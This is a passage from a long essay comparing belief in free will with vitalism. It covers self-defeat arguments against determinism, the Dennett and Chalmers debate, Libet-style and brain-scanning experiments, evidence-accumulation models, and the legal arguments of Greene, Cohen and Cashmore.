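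Smith accepts Churchland's criticism of Eccles but thinks Churchland wrongly wrote as if opponents of determinism must think that acting for a reason is uncaused. Most need only say that the earlier causes of a free act did not guarantee it. Libertarians of this kind do not believe in anything like a vital spirit, so the parody gives no reason to reject their view.

Defenders can also resist the parody by moving from reasoning to justification. Anyone can see that the anti-vitalist is alive before settling what life is. Nobody can see in the same way that a determinist's belief is justified. Lockie, in *How could we rationally suppose that we lack free will?*, summarises an argument that depends on this difference:

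1. A belief is justified only if the person reasoned as they ought to.
2. People ought to reason in a certain way only if they can.
3. If determinism is true, people lack the control over their thinking that this requires.
4. So if determinism is true, nobody is justified in believing anything, including determinism.

A determinist may reject the first premise and say, for instance, that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. Lockie accepts that philosophers can use such notions for many purposes, but he doubts that they can do without "ought" altogether, because anyone who recommends giving it up seems to be saying that people ought to. In *Transcendental arguments against eliminativism*, Lockie (2003) had already argued that the charge of begging the question is incompatible with eliminativism. This argument has some force, since accusing critics of begging the question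 seems to involve saying how they ought to argue.

But a determinist can keep "ought" and reject the third premise. Elzein and Pernu argue in *To be able to, or to be able not to?* that arguments of this type need the principle that a person is justified in asserting something only if they could also have asserted the opposite. This principle does not follow from the idea that "ought" implies "can", which requires only that people be able to reason well. People who do reason well are able to in at least one sense. The stronger principle is doubtful. Someone who has followed Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime number may be unable to believe that there is one, but this hardly makes their belief in the proof's conclusion unjustified.

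Free will sceptics face a slightly different charge of self-defeat, because many of them do not rely on determinism. They deny that people have the control needed for moral responsibility, but a person can have good evidence for a theory without deserving praise for believing it. Chevarie-Cossette concludes in *Is Free Will Scepticism Self-Defeating?* that the charge fails, but that sceptics should either accept that people can do otherwise or reject the principle that "ought" implies "can".

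Neither side tends to win the exchange. Boyle, Grisez and Tollefsen, in *Determinism, Freedom, and Self-Referential Arguments*, defend free choice but acknowledge that each position looks implausible to people who do not share its presuppositions, which is why each side accuses the other of begging the question. Even a successful version of Lockie's argument would show only that nobody can justifiably believe in determinism, and determinism could still be true.

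### The vitalist who asks about life itself

In the 1990s the comparison with vitalism took a different form. In 1995 the philosopher David Chalmers divided the questions about consciousness into "easy" problems and a "hard" one. The easy problems are to explain the mind's functions, meaning the things it does, such as telling stimuli apart, bringing information together and reporting on its own states. The hard problem is to explain why experience accompanies these functions at all.

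Daniel Dennett replied in 1996, in *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness*, with an imaginary vitalist who tells molecular biologists that they may well explain reproduction, growth, metabolism and self-repair, but that these are the easy problems of life and the hard problem is life itself. The vitalist claims he can imagine something that does all these things and isn't alive. Dennett thinks the only possible response is to tell such a person patiently that "you can't imagine what you say you can".

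He also thought that dividing the problems in this way could create a mystery. Scientists studying vision had once supposed that the eyes send a picture to somewhere in the middle of the brain, where understanding it begins. If they had set understanding aside as a separate hard problem, it would have looked very hard. But the analysis starts in the retina and continues from there, so once they had explained all the stages, nothing would be left to explain.

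Dennett said the same of experience. The features of his own consciousness that impressed him were his delight in some things, his obsessions, and his ability to be moved to tears by the memory of a death. He took all of these to be functions, or dispositions to perform them. If we subtract them, he wrote, all that remains is some people's conviction that there is something more. He compared adding experience to the basic features of physics to "cutism", the proposal to add cuteness because some things just are cute. He considered cutism worse than vitalism, since vitalists at least had independent facts they wanted to explain.

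In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* (1997), Chalmers replied that it was no accident that Dennett's vitalist was imaginary. Real vitalists asked how a merely physical system could reproduce or organise itself, not "Why are these functions accompanied by life?", so biologists answered their questions by explaining the functions. Chalmers argued that experience is different because it is one of the facts people start with, not something introduced to explain behaviour.

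Chalmers also questioned the subtraction argument. Nothing visible may remain of a colour without its hue, but a colour also has brightness and saturation, so it is more than its hue. Similarly, experience might be impossible without functions and still be more than functions.

The history mostly supports Chalmers's view of vitalism. Driesch's puzzle was about what an embryo does, and when Wolpert and others showed how cells could do it, very few people complained that the explanation left out life.

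There are exceptions, though. The English naturalist Nehemiah Grew argued in 1701 that life itself is incorporeal and that the atoms that make up bodies are not its proper subject, according to notes on Garrett's *Vitalism and Teleology in the Natural Philosophy of Nehemiah Grew (1641-1712)* (2003). Bohang Chen's recent claim that biologists have learned nothing about life itself is also fairly close to what Dennett imagined, although Chen does not defend entelechy. In *What the History of Vitalism Teaches Us About Consciousness* (2006), Garrett partly sides with Dennett, arguing that the analogy has merit and that scepticism is called for.

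Grew's example suggests that Chalmers was too quick to say that there was never a hard problem of life, even for vitalists. But Grew only partly matches Dennett's vitalist, who accepts a complete mechanical explanation of what living things do and still finds life mysterious, because no such explanation existed in 1701. A mistake about life also doesn't prove that Chalmers has made the same mistake about experience, though it does give people a reason to distrust the feeling that an explanation must leave something out.

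### What the defeat of vitalism settled

Other philosophers used the precedent more hopefully. John Searle, who firmly believed that experience is real, told an audience in 1996, "We've been in this situation before in the history of science." People once could not see how matter could be alive, but the puzzle went away as biologists learned much more about the mechanisms. Searle expected the same to happen with consciousness.

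LaPorte (2008), in *Might Overcoming the Explanatory Gap Be Like Overcoming Vitalism?*, tests this hope against what vitalists actually claimed. The explanatory gap is the difficulty of seeing why a particular brain process should feel as it does, or why it should feel like anything at all. Digestion presents no such gap, because chemists who know that substances in the stomach will break food down into chemicals the body can absorb and use cannot still deny that digestion will take place.

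Pain seems different. Philosophers traditionally use the firing of nerve fibres called C-fibres as a stand-in for whatever brain process goes with pain. LaPorte imagines a wounded soldier whose C-fibres fire normally but who tastes beer when they do. This would break the correlation between the firing and pain, but everything physiologists believe about when the fibres fire could still be true. By contrast, if a stomach produced the wrong chemicals under the right conditions, something would be wrong with the supposed laws of chemistry.

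He then sorts vitalism into seven claims. Three of them were that only living tissue can make organic chemicals, that only a vital factor can regulate development, and that special forces maintain living bodies. Knowledge of mechanisms or successful syntheses could refute these claims, and LaPorte argues that everybody could see this in advance. Vitalists doubted whether physical mechanisms actually did these things, but they were not baffled about how any mechanism *could* do them, as people are about experience.

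This isn't quite right about Driesch, who argued that no possible machine could do what a sea urchin embryo does. Searle can therefore cite one supposed impossibility that turned out to be a failure of imagination. But Driesch was still denying that a machine could perform a function, so the example does not close the gap LaPorte describes.

LaPorte's other four claims are that consciousness belongs to an immaterial life spirit, that free agency does too, that biology does not reduce to physics and chemistry, and that life is an emergent property, meaning roughly that it arises from an organism's parts but is in some way new. He says that discoveries about mechanisms have settled none of them. Biologists stopped discussing the first two, while philosophers continued to.

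Free will was part of the original dispute over vitalism. Driesch had treated freedom as one of his main arguments for entelechy, and the vitalist L. R. Wheeler was still appealing to "volition and free-will" in 1939. LaPorte counts free will among the parts of the dispute that remain unsettled. Anyone who argues that free will must fall because vitalism did is applying the outcome of one part of the dispute to another. The precedent is still relevant if free will turns out to resemble the parts that biologists did settle.

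### Whether anything about free will would remain

Dennett and Chalmers disagree about consciousness, but both ask whether anything remains to be explained once scientists have explained all the functions. For life, both answer no. For free will, the answer depends on whether the term means control, basic desert or the experience of choosing.

Control looks like a function, and Chalmers lists it as one, along with discrimination and report. Suppose neuroscientists could explain how Ted notices that he is thirsty, remembers that the last beer belongs to his flatmate, and either stops himself or doesn't. Suppose they could also explain why a phone call with bad news would have kept him on the sofa. It would then be odd to ask why control accompanies all this, just as it is odd to ask why life accompanies metabolism and reproduction.

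So a successful explanation of control would be a reduction. It would not show that control is unreal, just as the citric acid cycle does not show that metabolism is unreal. Patricia Churchland evidently sees it this way, and she did not conclude from her parody that people lack control. *Patricia Churchland on the effects of neurobiology on criminal law* (Why Evolution Is True, 2016) reproduces an answer in which she says that the brain is in all likelihood a causal machine and that the implications for criminal law are "absolutely nil". One of her reasons is that all mammals and birds have circuits for self-control, which learning modifies. Dennett also went on to defend a kind of free will that fits this description.

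A libertarian will object that real control requires an undetermined decision, and that explaining how Ted weighs reasons does not necessarily show whether his decision was undetermined. But that open question is about what caused the decision and whether those causes were sufficient, unlike the question of why brain processes feel like anything. Agent causation, the version of free will most like a vital force, is more vulnerable, because a complete explanation in terms of brain events would refute it or leave it no causal role.

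Whether Ted deserves, in the basic sense, to suffer for taking the beer is a moral question, and there is no reason to expect a further mechanism to answer it. Neuroscientists might explain why he took it and why his flatmate is angry, and biologists might explain how people came to punish one another, but none of these explanations would settle what he deserves. As Tümkaya notes, Patricia Churchland herself denies that anyone can deduce what ought to be from what is, though she thinks facts can illuminate moral questions.

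This gives defenders of desert little reassurance, because a moral question can remain open after the science is finished and still have the answer that nobody deserves anything in the basic sense. Scientific findings can also count against desert, if desert requires a kind of control that people turn out not to have. But this argument requires a defense of the moral premise that desert depends on such control, as well as the scientific premise that people lack it, whereas biologists needed no moral premise to reject the vital force.

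The dispute about consciousness also applies to the experience of choosing. Part of that experience is clearly functional, since people can report that they made a decision and can usually tell a movement they started from one that someone else caused. Dennett would say that explaining these and similar abilities explains the whole experience, while Chalmers would say that it leaves open why making a decision feels like anything.

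Even if Chalmers is right, his argument gives little support to free will. The feeling of choosing may be inaccurate even if no account of functions can explain it. A person who feels that a choice is open may be wrong, just as a person who feels the room spinning is wrong about the room. Chalmers's argument might protect the experience of deciding that Bergson described, but not the influence on the body that Bergson claimed for it. The body's behavior is a matter of functions, which Chalmers expects scientists to explain in the ordinary way.

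## Mechanistic explanations of decisions, 1983–2026

If scientists can explain deciding the way they explain other functions, we can judge their progress against biochemists' work on fermentation. A comparable explanation of a decision would identify the parts of the brain that make it, describe what each part does, and show that interfering with a part changes the decision in the expected way.

The most famous experiment on the subject had a much smaller aim, which was to compare two times.

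### Libet's clock

In 1965, the German researchers Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke described a slow negative drift in voltage at the top of the head, which can begin a second or more before a person moves voluntarily. They named it the readiness potential. The American physiologist Benjamin Libet wondered whether people become aware of wanting to move as early as this drift begins.

Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, had students watch a spot of light travel round a screen like the hand of a clock, once every 2.56 seconds. After at least one full circuit, each student bent the fingers or wrist of their right hand whenever they felt like it, then reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the forearm recorded when the muscle became active, and electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential.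 Because the potential is too faint to measure reliably before a single movement, the researchers averaged their recordings over 40 movements at a time. Five of the six students produced usable data.

The average times, counting back from the moment the muscle became active, were roughly these:

- 1,000 milliseconds before: the readiness potential began, in series where the student recalled planning some of the movements.
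- 550 milliseconds before: the readiness potential began, in series where every movement felt spontaneous.
- 200 milliseconds before: the student became aware of wanting to move.
- 85 milliseconds before: the student became aware of actually moving.

Even when the movements felt spontaneous, brain activity began about 350 milliseconds before participants were aware of wanting to move. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can initiate a voluntary act unconsciously.

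The last time in the list is odd, since nobody can notice a movement before the muscle has done anything. The students also timed a faint pulse on the back of the hand about 50 milliseconds too early on average. Errors of this size can't account for a gap of 350 milliseconds, and correcting for the error in timing the pulse makes the gap a little wider. A more serious worry is that the clock makes people turn a continuous experience into a single moment, as Guggisberg and Mottaz (2013) point out in *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*. They think that, at worst, people have no direct access to their intentions and work out the time afterwards from what they saw and felt.

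Although Libet's experiment is widely cited, no one pooled the evidence from experiments of this kind until 2021, when Braun, Wessler and Friese published *A meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments*. They found results largely consistent with Libet's, but they called the evidence base "remarkably thin" and found high uncertainty about the time difference at the centre of the debate.

### Predicting a button press

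Libet's students had only one movement to make, so the readiness potential could show at most that they were about to move. *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment in which people chose between two buttons, one under each index finger. The participants lay in a brain scanner and watched a letter that changed every half-second. When they felt the urge, they chose a button and pressed it at once. Afterwards they picked out the letter that had been on the screen when they decided. On average they pressed about 22 seconds into each trial.

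The scanner tracked changes in blood flow, which follow the activity of neurons after a delay. Soon and colleagues trained a computer program to recognise patterns that tended to precede a left or right press. Two regions carried some information about the coming choice, one at the very front of the brain and one towards the back, in the parietal cortex. The fine pattern of activity in these regions differed slightly depending on which button the person was going to press, although overall activity did not rise before a decision. The program could use this difference 7 seconds before the person reported deciding. Allowing for the delay in blood flow, the underlying activity may have come up to 10 seconds before.

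However, these early predictions were not very accurate. Guggisberg and Mottaz put the accuracy at 55 to 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. It takes one bit of information to specify which of two buttons a person will press, and a prediction that is right 60% of the time supplies about 0.03 of a bit.

A program can predict choices equally well without a brain scanner. People who try to choose at random switch too often between the options. In *Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes*, Lages, Boyle and Jaworska (2013) report two experiments in which a program predicted each choice from the one before, with accuracies of 61.6% and 64.1%. They suspected that the scans were picking up traces of the previous choice, which would help to predict the next one.

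Soon, Allefeld and colleagues (2014), in *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices*, accepted that their participants' choices were predictable to about this extent, but they had a good answer to the suspicion. Suppose the previous choice predicts the next one 64% of the time, and the scan reveals the previous choice with accuracy *q*. A prediction made in this way is right either when both steps are right or when both are wrong, so its accuracy is

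0.64*q* + 0.36(1 − *q*) = 0.36 + 0.28*q*

To reach 60%, *q* would have to be about 0.86. The scans would therefore have to reveal the previous choice far more clearly than the next one. Soon and colleagues looked for the previous choice in the same signals and found no trace of it.

The early signals are therefore probably related to the coming choice. *Decoding the contents and strength of imagery before volitional engagement* describes a later scanning experiment that passed the same check and found such signals up to 11 seconds before people chose what to imagine. But a slight bias towards the left button is not yet a decision to press it. Medical Xpress (2008) quotes the researchers as saying "we do not know yet where the final decision is made".

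### Noise that crosses a threshold

Libet assumed that the readiness potential shows the brain preparing a particular movement. Almost everyone accepted this until *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* (Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene, 2012) proposed that most of the potential might be noise.

In their model, a quantity *x* stands for activity in the motor system. Over each short interval *Δt* it changes by

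*Δx* = (*I* − *kx*)*Δt* + noise

Here *I* is a steady push from the participant's general intention to move before too long, and *k* is a leak that pulls *x* back down. Together they hold *x* somewhat below a threshold, while random fluctuations carry it up and down. The participant moves when a fluctuation carries *x* over the threshold.

This can explain why the readiness potential looks like a gradual build-up. Suppose an investor sells shares as soon as their price first reaches £100. If we average the prices over the days before many such sales, the average will climb smoothly towards £100, even if every daily change was random. The investor did not decide to sell when the climb began. Researchers who average brain activity over the seconds before a movement select their data in the same way, because they look only at stretches that ended with a threshold crossing.

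Schurger and colleagues repeated Libet's task with 16 people. They set the model's parameters to match how long people waited before moving, and the same parameters closely reproduced the shape of the early readiness potential. In the model, activity crosses the threshold only about 150 milliseconds before the movement, and participants reported an urge to move 152 milliseconds before it, on average. If the crossing is the decision, people became aware of deciding at about the time they decided.

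They also tested the prediction that if activity drifts up and down constantly, people should respond faster to a signal that comes when it is close to the threshold. In some trials a click sounded at a random time, and the participant had to press the button as fast as possible. The recordings before the fastest third of responses did show a negative drift that began well before the unpredictable click. The researchers excluded the few trials in which participants said they had been about to move anyway. Fast responses were also no more common late in a trial than early, so a steady build-up of readiness does not explain them.

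This is a strong alternative to Libet's interpretation, but Schurger and colleagues say they have not proved it. Some later findings suggest that noise is not the full explanation. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (2018), Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues found that brain recordings vary less from trial to trial before people act on their own initiative, which suggests a consistent process of preparation. *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice* reports that researchers could predict mice's lever pulls 3 to 5 seconds in advance from neural activity that was more structured than random noise.

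According to *Probing for intentions* (2025), the early part of the readiness potential does not reflect people's awareness that they are preparing to move, and scientists still disagree about what it does reflect. Researchers have also questioned some basic findings about the potential. In 2020 a group led by Hyeong-Dong Park reported that it depends on whether people are breathing in or out. *No evidence for modulation of the readiness potential by respiratory phase* (2026) reports that a reanalysis of that group's data from 52 people, along with new data from 17 others, did not support the claim.

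### Picking and choosing

A shopper who takes one of two identical tins of soup is picking, while one who compares the prices of different soups is choosing for a reason. The experiments of Libet and Soon were about picking. The participants had no reason to move at one moment rather than another or to prefer the left button, and they tried not to have one because the experimenters had asked them to be spontaneous.

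Libet's participants did have a reason to move at some point, because they had agreed to take part. *The performance of mind* (2026) uses this to object to the usual reading of Libet, arguing that the participants had already consciously decided to move and only their awareness of the exact moment came late. Similarly, *Why neuroscience does not disprove free will* (2019) argues that the intentions people form at the start of the experiment set up the process that later produces the movement. Schurger and colleagues give an everyday example. If you put a cup of coffee within reach while you read the newspaper, you put it there because you wanted coffee, even though random fluctuations may explain why you reach for it now instead of half a second later.

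Libet was not entirely consistent about how far his results extended. Racine (2017), in *A Proposal for a Scientifically-Informed and Instrumentalist Account of Free Will*, quotes two exceptions from the 1983 paper. One was that people might consciously veto a movement that had begun unconsciously. The other was that the evidence did not rule out conscious control of actions that follow deliberation. But *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism* quotes Libet as writing in 1985 that his findings "may be applicable to all consciously intended acts".

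The veto now looks doubtful. In a 2021 review, Schurger, Hu and colleagues cite an estimate that people can no longer stop a movement from about 200 milliseconds before it starts, which is when Libet thought they became able to veto it. The exception for deliberation has held up better. Schurger and colleagues also note that few of the decisions for which people hold one another responsible resemble a spontaneous flick of the wrist. Why Evolution Is True quotes John-Dylan Haynes, who led the 2008 scanning study, as saying that decisions about which house to buy or which job to take "aren't decisions that we can implement very well in our brain scanners".

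The experiments do suggest that people are poor judges of exactly when they made up their minds, and that they can be wrong about whether they did so at all. In an experiment by Adam Bear and Paul Bloom, people quickly chose one of five circles before one of them turned red at random. Their choice should have matched the red circle about 20% of the time, but when a circle turned red very soon, they claimed to have chosen it more than 30% of the time. They had probably sometimes seen the red circle first and believed afterwards that they had already chosen it. In Scientific American's *Philosophy versus Neuroscience on the Question of Free Will*, a philosopher accepts that people can confuse the order of events over such short times, but asks what this has to do with comparing prices in a shop.

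This argument for free will should not be overstated, because choosing for a reason also takes place in a brain, and unconscious activity very likely precedes it. The experiments do not show that this activity bypasses a person's reasons, since the tasks gave participants hardly any reason to act one way rather than another. *Action fluency and conscious intention* (2026) lists responsiveness to reasons as one of several features that make an action voluntary, and notes that most neuroscientific studies have examined only one such feature at a time.

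### How evidence accumulation works

Schurger and his colleagues adapted their model from research on a different kind of decision, in which there is a right answer and some evidence for it. In a common experiment of this kind, a person or a monkey watches a cloud of dots. Some of the dots drift together to the left or the right while the rest move at random, and the observer has to indicate the direction of the drift. The observer makes this choice for a reason, although a very simple one.

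No single glimpse of the dots is reliable, so it makes sense to add up many of them. In the standard model, a running total starts at zero, rises with evidence for rightward motion and falls with evidence for leftward motion. The observer answers "right" when the total reaches an upper bound, *A*, and "left" when it reaches a lower bound, −*A*. If the dots are moving right, the total rises at an average rate *v*, called the drift. The total also fluctuates randomly, so in a short time *Δt* it changes by *vΔt* plus a random amount with a standard deviation of *s*√*Δt*, where *s* is the size of the fluctuations.

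These assumptions are enough to calculate how often the observer will be right. Suppose that left and right are equally likely beforehand and that the motion is equally strong either way. When the total stands at *x*, comparing how probable that total would be with a drift of *v* and with a drift of −*v* gives odds of exp(2*vx*/*s*²) to 1 in favour of "right". An observer who answers "right" always does so at *x* = *A*, and so always at the same odds. Converting the odds into a probability gives the chance of a correct choice:

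*P* = 1/(1 + exp(−2*vA*/*s*²))

The mean decision time, *T*, follows from where the total finishes. It ends at *A* when the observer is right and at −*A* when the observer is wrong, so its average finishing point is *A*(2*P* − 1). The noise averages out to zero, which means that the drift alone must account for this distance, and *vT* = *A*(2*P* − 1). Since 2*P* − 1 is equal to tanh(*vA*/*s*²), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent,

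*T* = (*A*/*v*) tanh(*vA*/*s*²)

With the noise *s* set to 1, the formulas give these results:

| Drift *v* | Bound *A* | Chance of a correct choice | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.73 | 3.70 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

When the evidence is strong, as in the top row, the observer is usually right and fairly quick. Weaker evidence makes the observer slower and less accurate. To be more careful, the observer can double the bound, which raises accuracy from 62% to 73% but takes nearly four times as long. The model explains this familiar trade-off between speed and accuracy with a change in a single number.

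In the bottom row there is no evidence, but the observer still reaches a decision because noise eventually carries the total to one of the two bounds. (The formula for *T* can't be used directly when *v* is zero, but its value approaches *A*²/*s*² as *v* shrinks to zero.) Schurger's account of Libet's task is similar, but it has one threshold instead of two and adds a leak and a steady push.

The simplest version of the model has known faults. For instance, it implies that wrong answers take as long as right ones on average, but in many experiments they don't. Researchers usually fix this by letting the drift or the starting point vary from trial to trial. This improves the fit but also makes the model easier to fit to any behaviour, so a close match to behaviour is not enough to show that brains work this way.

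### Looking for the accumulator

Neuroscientists have found many neurons that fire faster and faster until a choice is made, as might be expected if brains add up evidence. In monkeys watching moving dots, certain neurons in the parietal cortex fire faster as the evidence comes in, and their firing rises more steeply when the motion is stronger. Others in the frontal and premotor cortex behave similarly. This strongly supported the model, because researchers had used it to explain behaviour before they found neurons that seemed to carry it out.

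But a neuron's activity can track a decision without helping to make it. A speedometer tracks a car's speed, but disconnecting it doesn't slow the car down. The corresponding test in the brain is to silence the neurons and see whether the animal's choices get worse. In 2016 Leor Katz and colleagues temporarily silenced the parietal area that contains many of the best-known ramping neurons in monkeys. The monkeys judged the moving dots about as well as before. They did much worse when the researchers silenced an area that detects visual motion.

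Such results have at least two possible explanations. The ramping neurons might only receive a copy of a decision that other neurons make, or they might normally contribute to the decision, but other regions can make it without them. Either way, the experiments ruled out what had looked like the best candidate for the accumulator. Biochemists had an easier time with the citric acid cycle, because blocking one of its enzymes stops the cycle.

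Part of the difficulty was that each laboratory tended to record from a few regions it already thought were important. To avoid this, the International Brain Laboratory had twelve laboratories train mice on the same task and record from almost the whole brain. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from 139 mice. The researchers recorded 621,733 signals in 279 brain areas. Some of these signals may combine several cells, but 75,708 could be confidently identified as single neurons.

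In each trial, a striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a small wheel with its front paws to bring the patch to the centre. It received a drop of water for a correct turn and a burst of noise for a wrong one. The patch was sometimes faint and sometimes absent. The mice were right 81% of the time overall. When there was no patch, they were still right 59% of the time, because they had learned that one side was more likely to be correct for long stretches of trials.

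Information about the patch reached the visual part of the thalamus, a relay station, after about 34 milliseconds, and the primary visual cortex after about 42. It appeared in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain only after 100 milliseconds or more, and there the activity ramped up as an accumulator's should. Signals about the coming choice were much more widespread. In the tenth of a second before the wheel moved, about 4% of all neurons fired differently depending on which way the mouse would turn it, even after Meshulam and colleagues allowed for what was on the screen. These neurons were in the cortex, thalamus, midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum, and some of the strongest signals came from the hindbrain, which few people studying decisions had looked at.

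Meshulam and colleagues conclude that the data rule out any model in which only a limited set of brain systems produces the behaviour. This makes it less surprising that animals can manage without one of the regions involved. However, the researchers could not tell whether the regions do different jobs in making the decision. The map shows where the information is and when it arrives, but finding out what each part contributes will take many more experiments that silence or stimulate neurons. Some have already been done, and there is evidence, for example, that structures below the cortex play a causal role in animals' choices.

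Neuroscientists have a good account of what the brain has to compute to make simple choices, and they know roughly when and where the relevant signals appear. They know less about how the parts work together than biochemists knew about fermentation by the mid-twentieth century. Still, the account is a mechanistic explanation, though an unfinished one, and so far it has not required any influence from outside the brain's ordinary activity.

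### Decisions that people think about

Suppose Ted is wondering whether to take his flatmate's last beer. If the accumulation model applied to his decision, his thirst would push the total towards one bound and his respect for his flatmate would push it towards the other, until the total reached one of them.

This might be true, but at present it explains very little. In the dots task, experimenters control the strength of the evidence, so they can weaken the motion and check whether choices become slower and less accurate by the amount the model predicts. Nobody has an independent measure of how strongly the thought of a disappointed flatmate counts against a beer. If Ted takes the beer, we can say that his thirst had the greater drift, but we could just as easily have said the opposite if he had left it.

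Ted may also do more than add up the considerations he already has. He might remember that his flatmate finished the milk yesterday, decide that this is a poor excuse, and then think of a new option, going to the shop. The standard model starts with two fixed options and one kind of evidence, so it doesn't explain how a person finds a new option or realizes that a consideration is irrelevant.

Serious moral decisions are hard to study this way because the experiments require many repetitions. Libet needed 40 movements to get one usable readiness potential, and the mice in the 2025 study completed an average of 645 trials in a session. A person makes a serious moral decision, such as whether to report a friend to the police, only once, and it would no longer be the same kind of decision if repeated hundreds of times. Researchers can ask people about imaginary dilemmas instead, and damage to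 certain parts of the frontal lobes can change the answers. They therefore know that those parts matter, much as nineteenth-century chemists knew that yeast mattered to fermentation before they knew what it contained.

No one has yet explained a considered moral decision mechanistically, but that is not evidence that such decisions lack a mechanism. Driesch wrongly inferred from a similar gap in explanation that the development of the embryo had no mechanism.

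## The claim that belief in free will is vitalism, 2004–2023

Although nobody has explained a serious moral decision mechanistically, Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen, two psychologists at Princeton, thought that neuroscience would change people's minds about free will long before it could explain such a decision. In *For the law, neuroscience changes nothing and everything* (2004), they predicted that the criminal law, as written, could accommodate anything neuroscientists discovered, but that neuroscience would transform the law anyway.

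### Was it him or his brain?

The law can accommodate neuroscience because it assumes little. It holds people responsible if they have a general capacity for rational choice, and excuses those who lack it, such as small children and people with severe delusions. A defendant isn't excused because their brain caused the crime, since everybody's brain causes everything they do. The legal scholar Stephen Morse uses the term "fundamental psycholegal error" for the belief that an act is excusable just because someone has found its cause. Greene and Cohen agree with him about the law.

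But Greene and Cohen think most people make this error, because rationality isn't what people really care about. When people hear that a violent man has a damaged brain, they ask whether it was really him or his brain, as if he were something separate from it. Greene and Cohen found the same habit in two experts who argued that teenagers' judgement is too immature for them to deserve the death penalty, and who hoped brain research would strengthen the case. Scientists can tell that a brain region matters for rational judgement only by comparing it with how rationally people behave. If teenagers' behaviour already shows that they are immature, a brain scan adds nothing to the legal argument. Greene and Cohen suspect that scans appeal to people because they let them blame the brain instead of the teenager.

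Greene and Cohen also imagine a man called Mr Puppet. A team of scientists chose all his genes and scripted every important event of his childhood so that he would become a criminal, and he has now killed someone in a drug deal. The method works on 95% of the people the scientists design. Mr Puppet is as rational as any other murderer, so the law would convict him, but most people feel that this would be unfair. Greene and Cohen argue that he differs from other defendants only in that someone planned his genes and upbringing, since the others didn't choose theirs either.

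On this view, ordinary ideas of desert depend on a libertarian belief in free will, which the law does not officially share. Greene and Cohen expect neuroscience to undermine this belief by making the brain a "transparent bottleneck". Everything that influences a person's behaviour, from their genes to their grandmother's advice, must act through their brain, and scientists may one day be able to watch it happen. They imagine a film of a person's brain as the person chooses between soup and salad, with the neurons for soup in red and those for salad in blue. Jurors who had grown up with such films would see little point in asking whether a man who killed his wife in a jealous rage truly deserved to suffer. They would still punish him, to deter others and protect the public.

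Greene and Cohen compare belief in free will with the beliefs that the Earth is at the centre of the universe and that humans are unrelated to other species. They expect people to abandon it too, though perhaps not in everyday life. Physicists have shown that space is curved, but shoppers can still find their way round a supermarket as if it were flat. Engineers who launch spacecraft must account for the curvature. Greene and Cohen think that courts deciding whether to execute someone are more like the engineers.

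Their evidence that people are natural libertarians is fairly weak. They cite a 1944 film by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel in which a large triangle chases a small circle, and viewers cannot help seeing the triangle as a bully. From this and other research, they infer that people have a separate mental system for understanding minds, and suggest that it treats a mind as an uncaused cause. But viewers can think that the triangle wants to hurt the circle without thinking that this desire has no cause.

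### Genes, environment and chance

Anthony Cashmore compared belief in free will to vitalism in *The Lucretian swerve* (2010). He is a plant biologist at the University of Pennsylvania who had studied how plants detect light. The National Academy of Sciences invites its new members to write an inaugural article for its journal, and Cashmore used his to argue that free will is an illusion and that the courts should stop relying on it. BioEdge's *Free will an illusion, says noted US biologist* remarked on how far the subject was from his own field.

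Cashmore first argues that people are not responsible for their behaviour because their genes and environment produce it, and they are not responsible for either. He then adds chance as a third influence. Even genetically identical animals in a constant environment grow different connections between their neurons, so differences between identical twins need not come from how their parents treated them. Chance may make determinism false, but Cashmore doesn't think it makes people responsible for their behaviour, because they are not responsible for chance events in their brains either.

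The philosopher John Searle had described free will as the belief that people could often have done otherwise. Cashmore objects that chance alone would make that belief true. He therefore defines free will as a belief that some component of behaviour goes beyond the unavoidable effects of a person's genetic and environmental history and any randomness in the laws of nature.

By this definition, the will has to affect what the body does without being a product of genes, environment and chance. Cashmore says that if someone discovered what produced it, it would no longer be free. Descartes could explain such a will because he thought that an immaterial soul acts on the body through the pineal gland. Cashmore notes that scientists claim to have given up this idea, and he cannot see what else could support free will.

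Cashmore suspects that biologists are complacent about free will because they have been so successful. In a few decades they explained heredity, the diversity of the immune system and much of development, so they may assume somebody will eventually find a molecular basis for free will too. This is an odd mistake to attribute to supposed vitalists, because a vitalist thinks no molecular basis exists, while these biologists expect free will to be reduced to molecules, as metabolism was. Cashmore rejects their hope because, by his definition, nothing with a molecular basis would count as free will.

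### The bowl of sugar

Cashmore's most quoted remark is that "we have no more free will than a bowl of sugar". If his definition is right, this is true, since neither has any. But the comparison makes it easy to forget how much else separates people from sugar. A person can decide not to swat a fly, and even the fly can avoid a newspaper. Cashmore does not deny this. He admires the complexity of the brain and thinks that consciousness influences behaviour, for example by making people feel worse about antisocial acts. He cites Libet's experiment as consistent with the idea that consciousness merely follows brain activity, but argues that consciousness must have some effect, or it would have had no evolutionary advantage.

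Larson, Jensen and Lehman (2012), in *The Chemical Origin of Behavior is Rooted in Abiogenesis*, answer Cashmore as chemists. They contrast RNA with a reaction that produces sugars from formaldehyde and a related compound. The sugar reaction is complicated and sustains itself but has no heredity. A long RNA molecule can fold by either of two routes, depending partly on random movements of its atoms, and natural selection can act on the results. They call this a crude kind of choice, from which real decisions later evolved. The folding is still only chemistry and chance, so Cashmore would not count it as free will. But their account shows how someone who rejects any special agent can still distinguish things that choose from things that don't.

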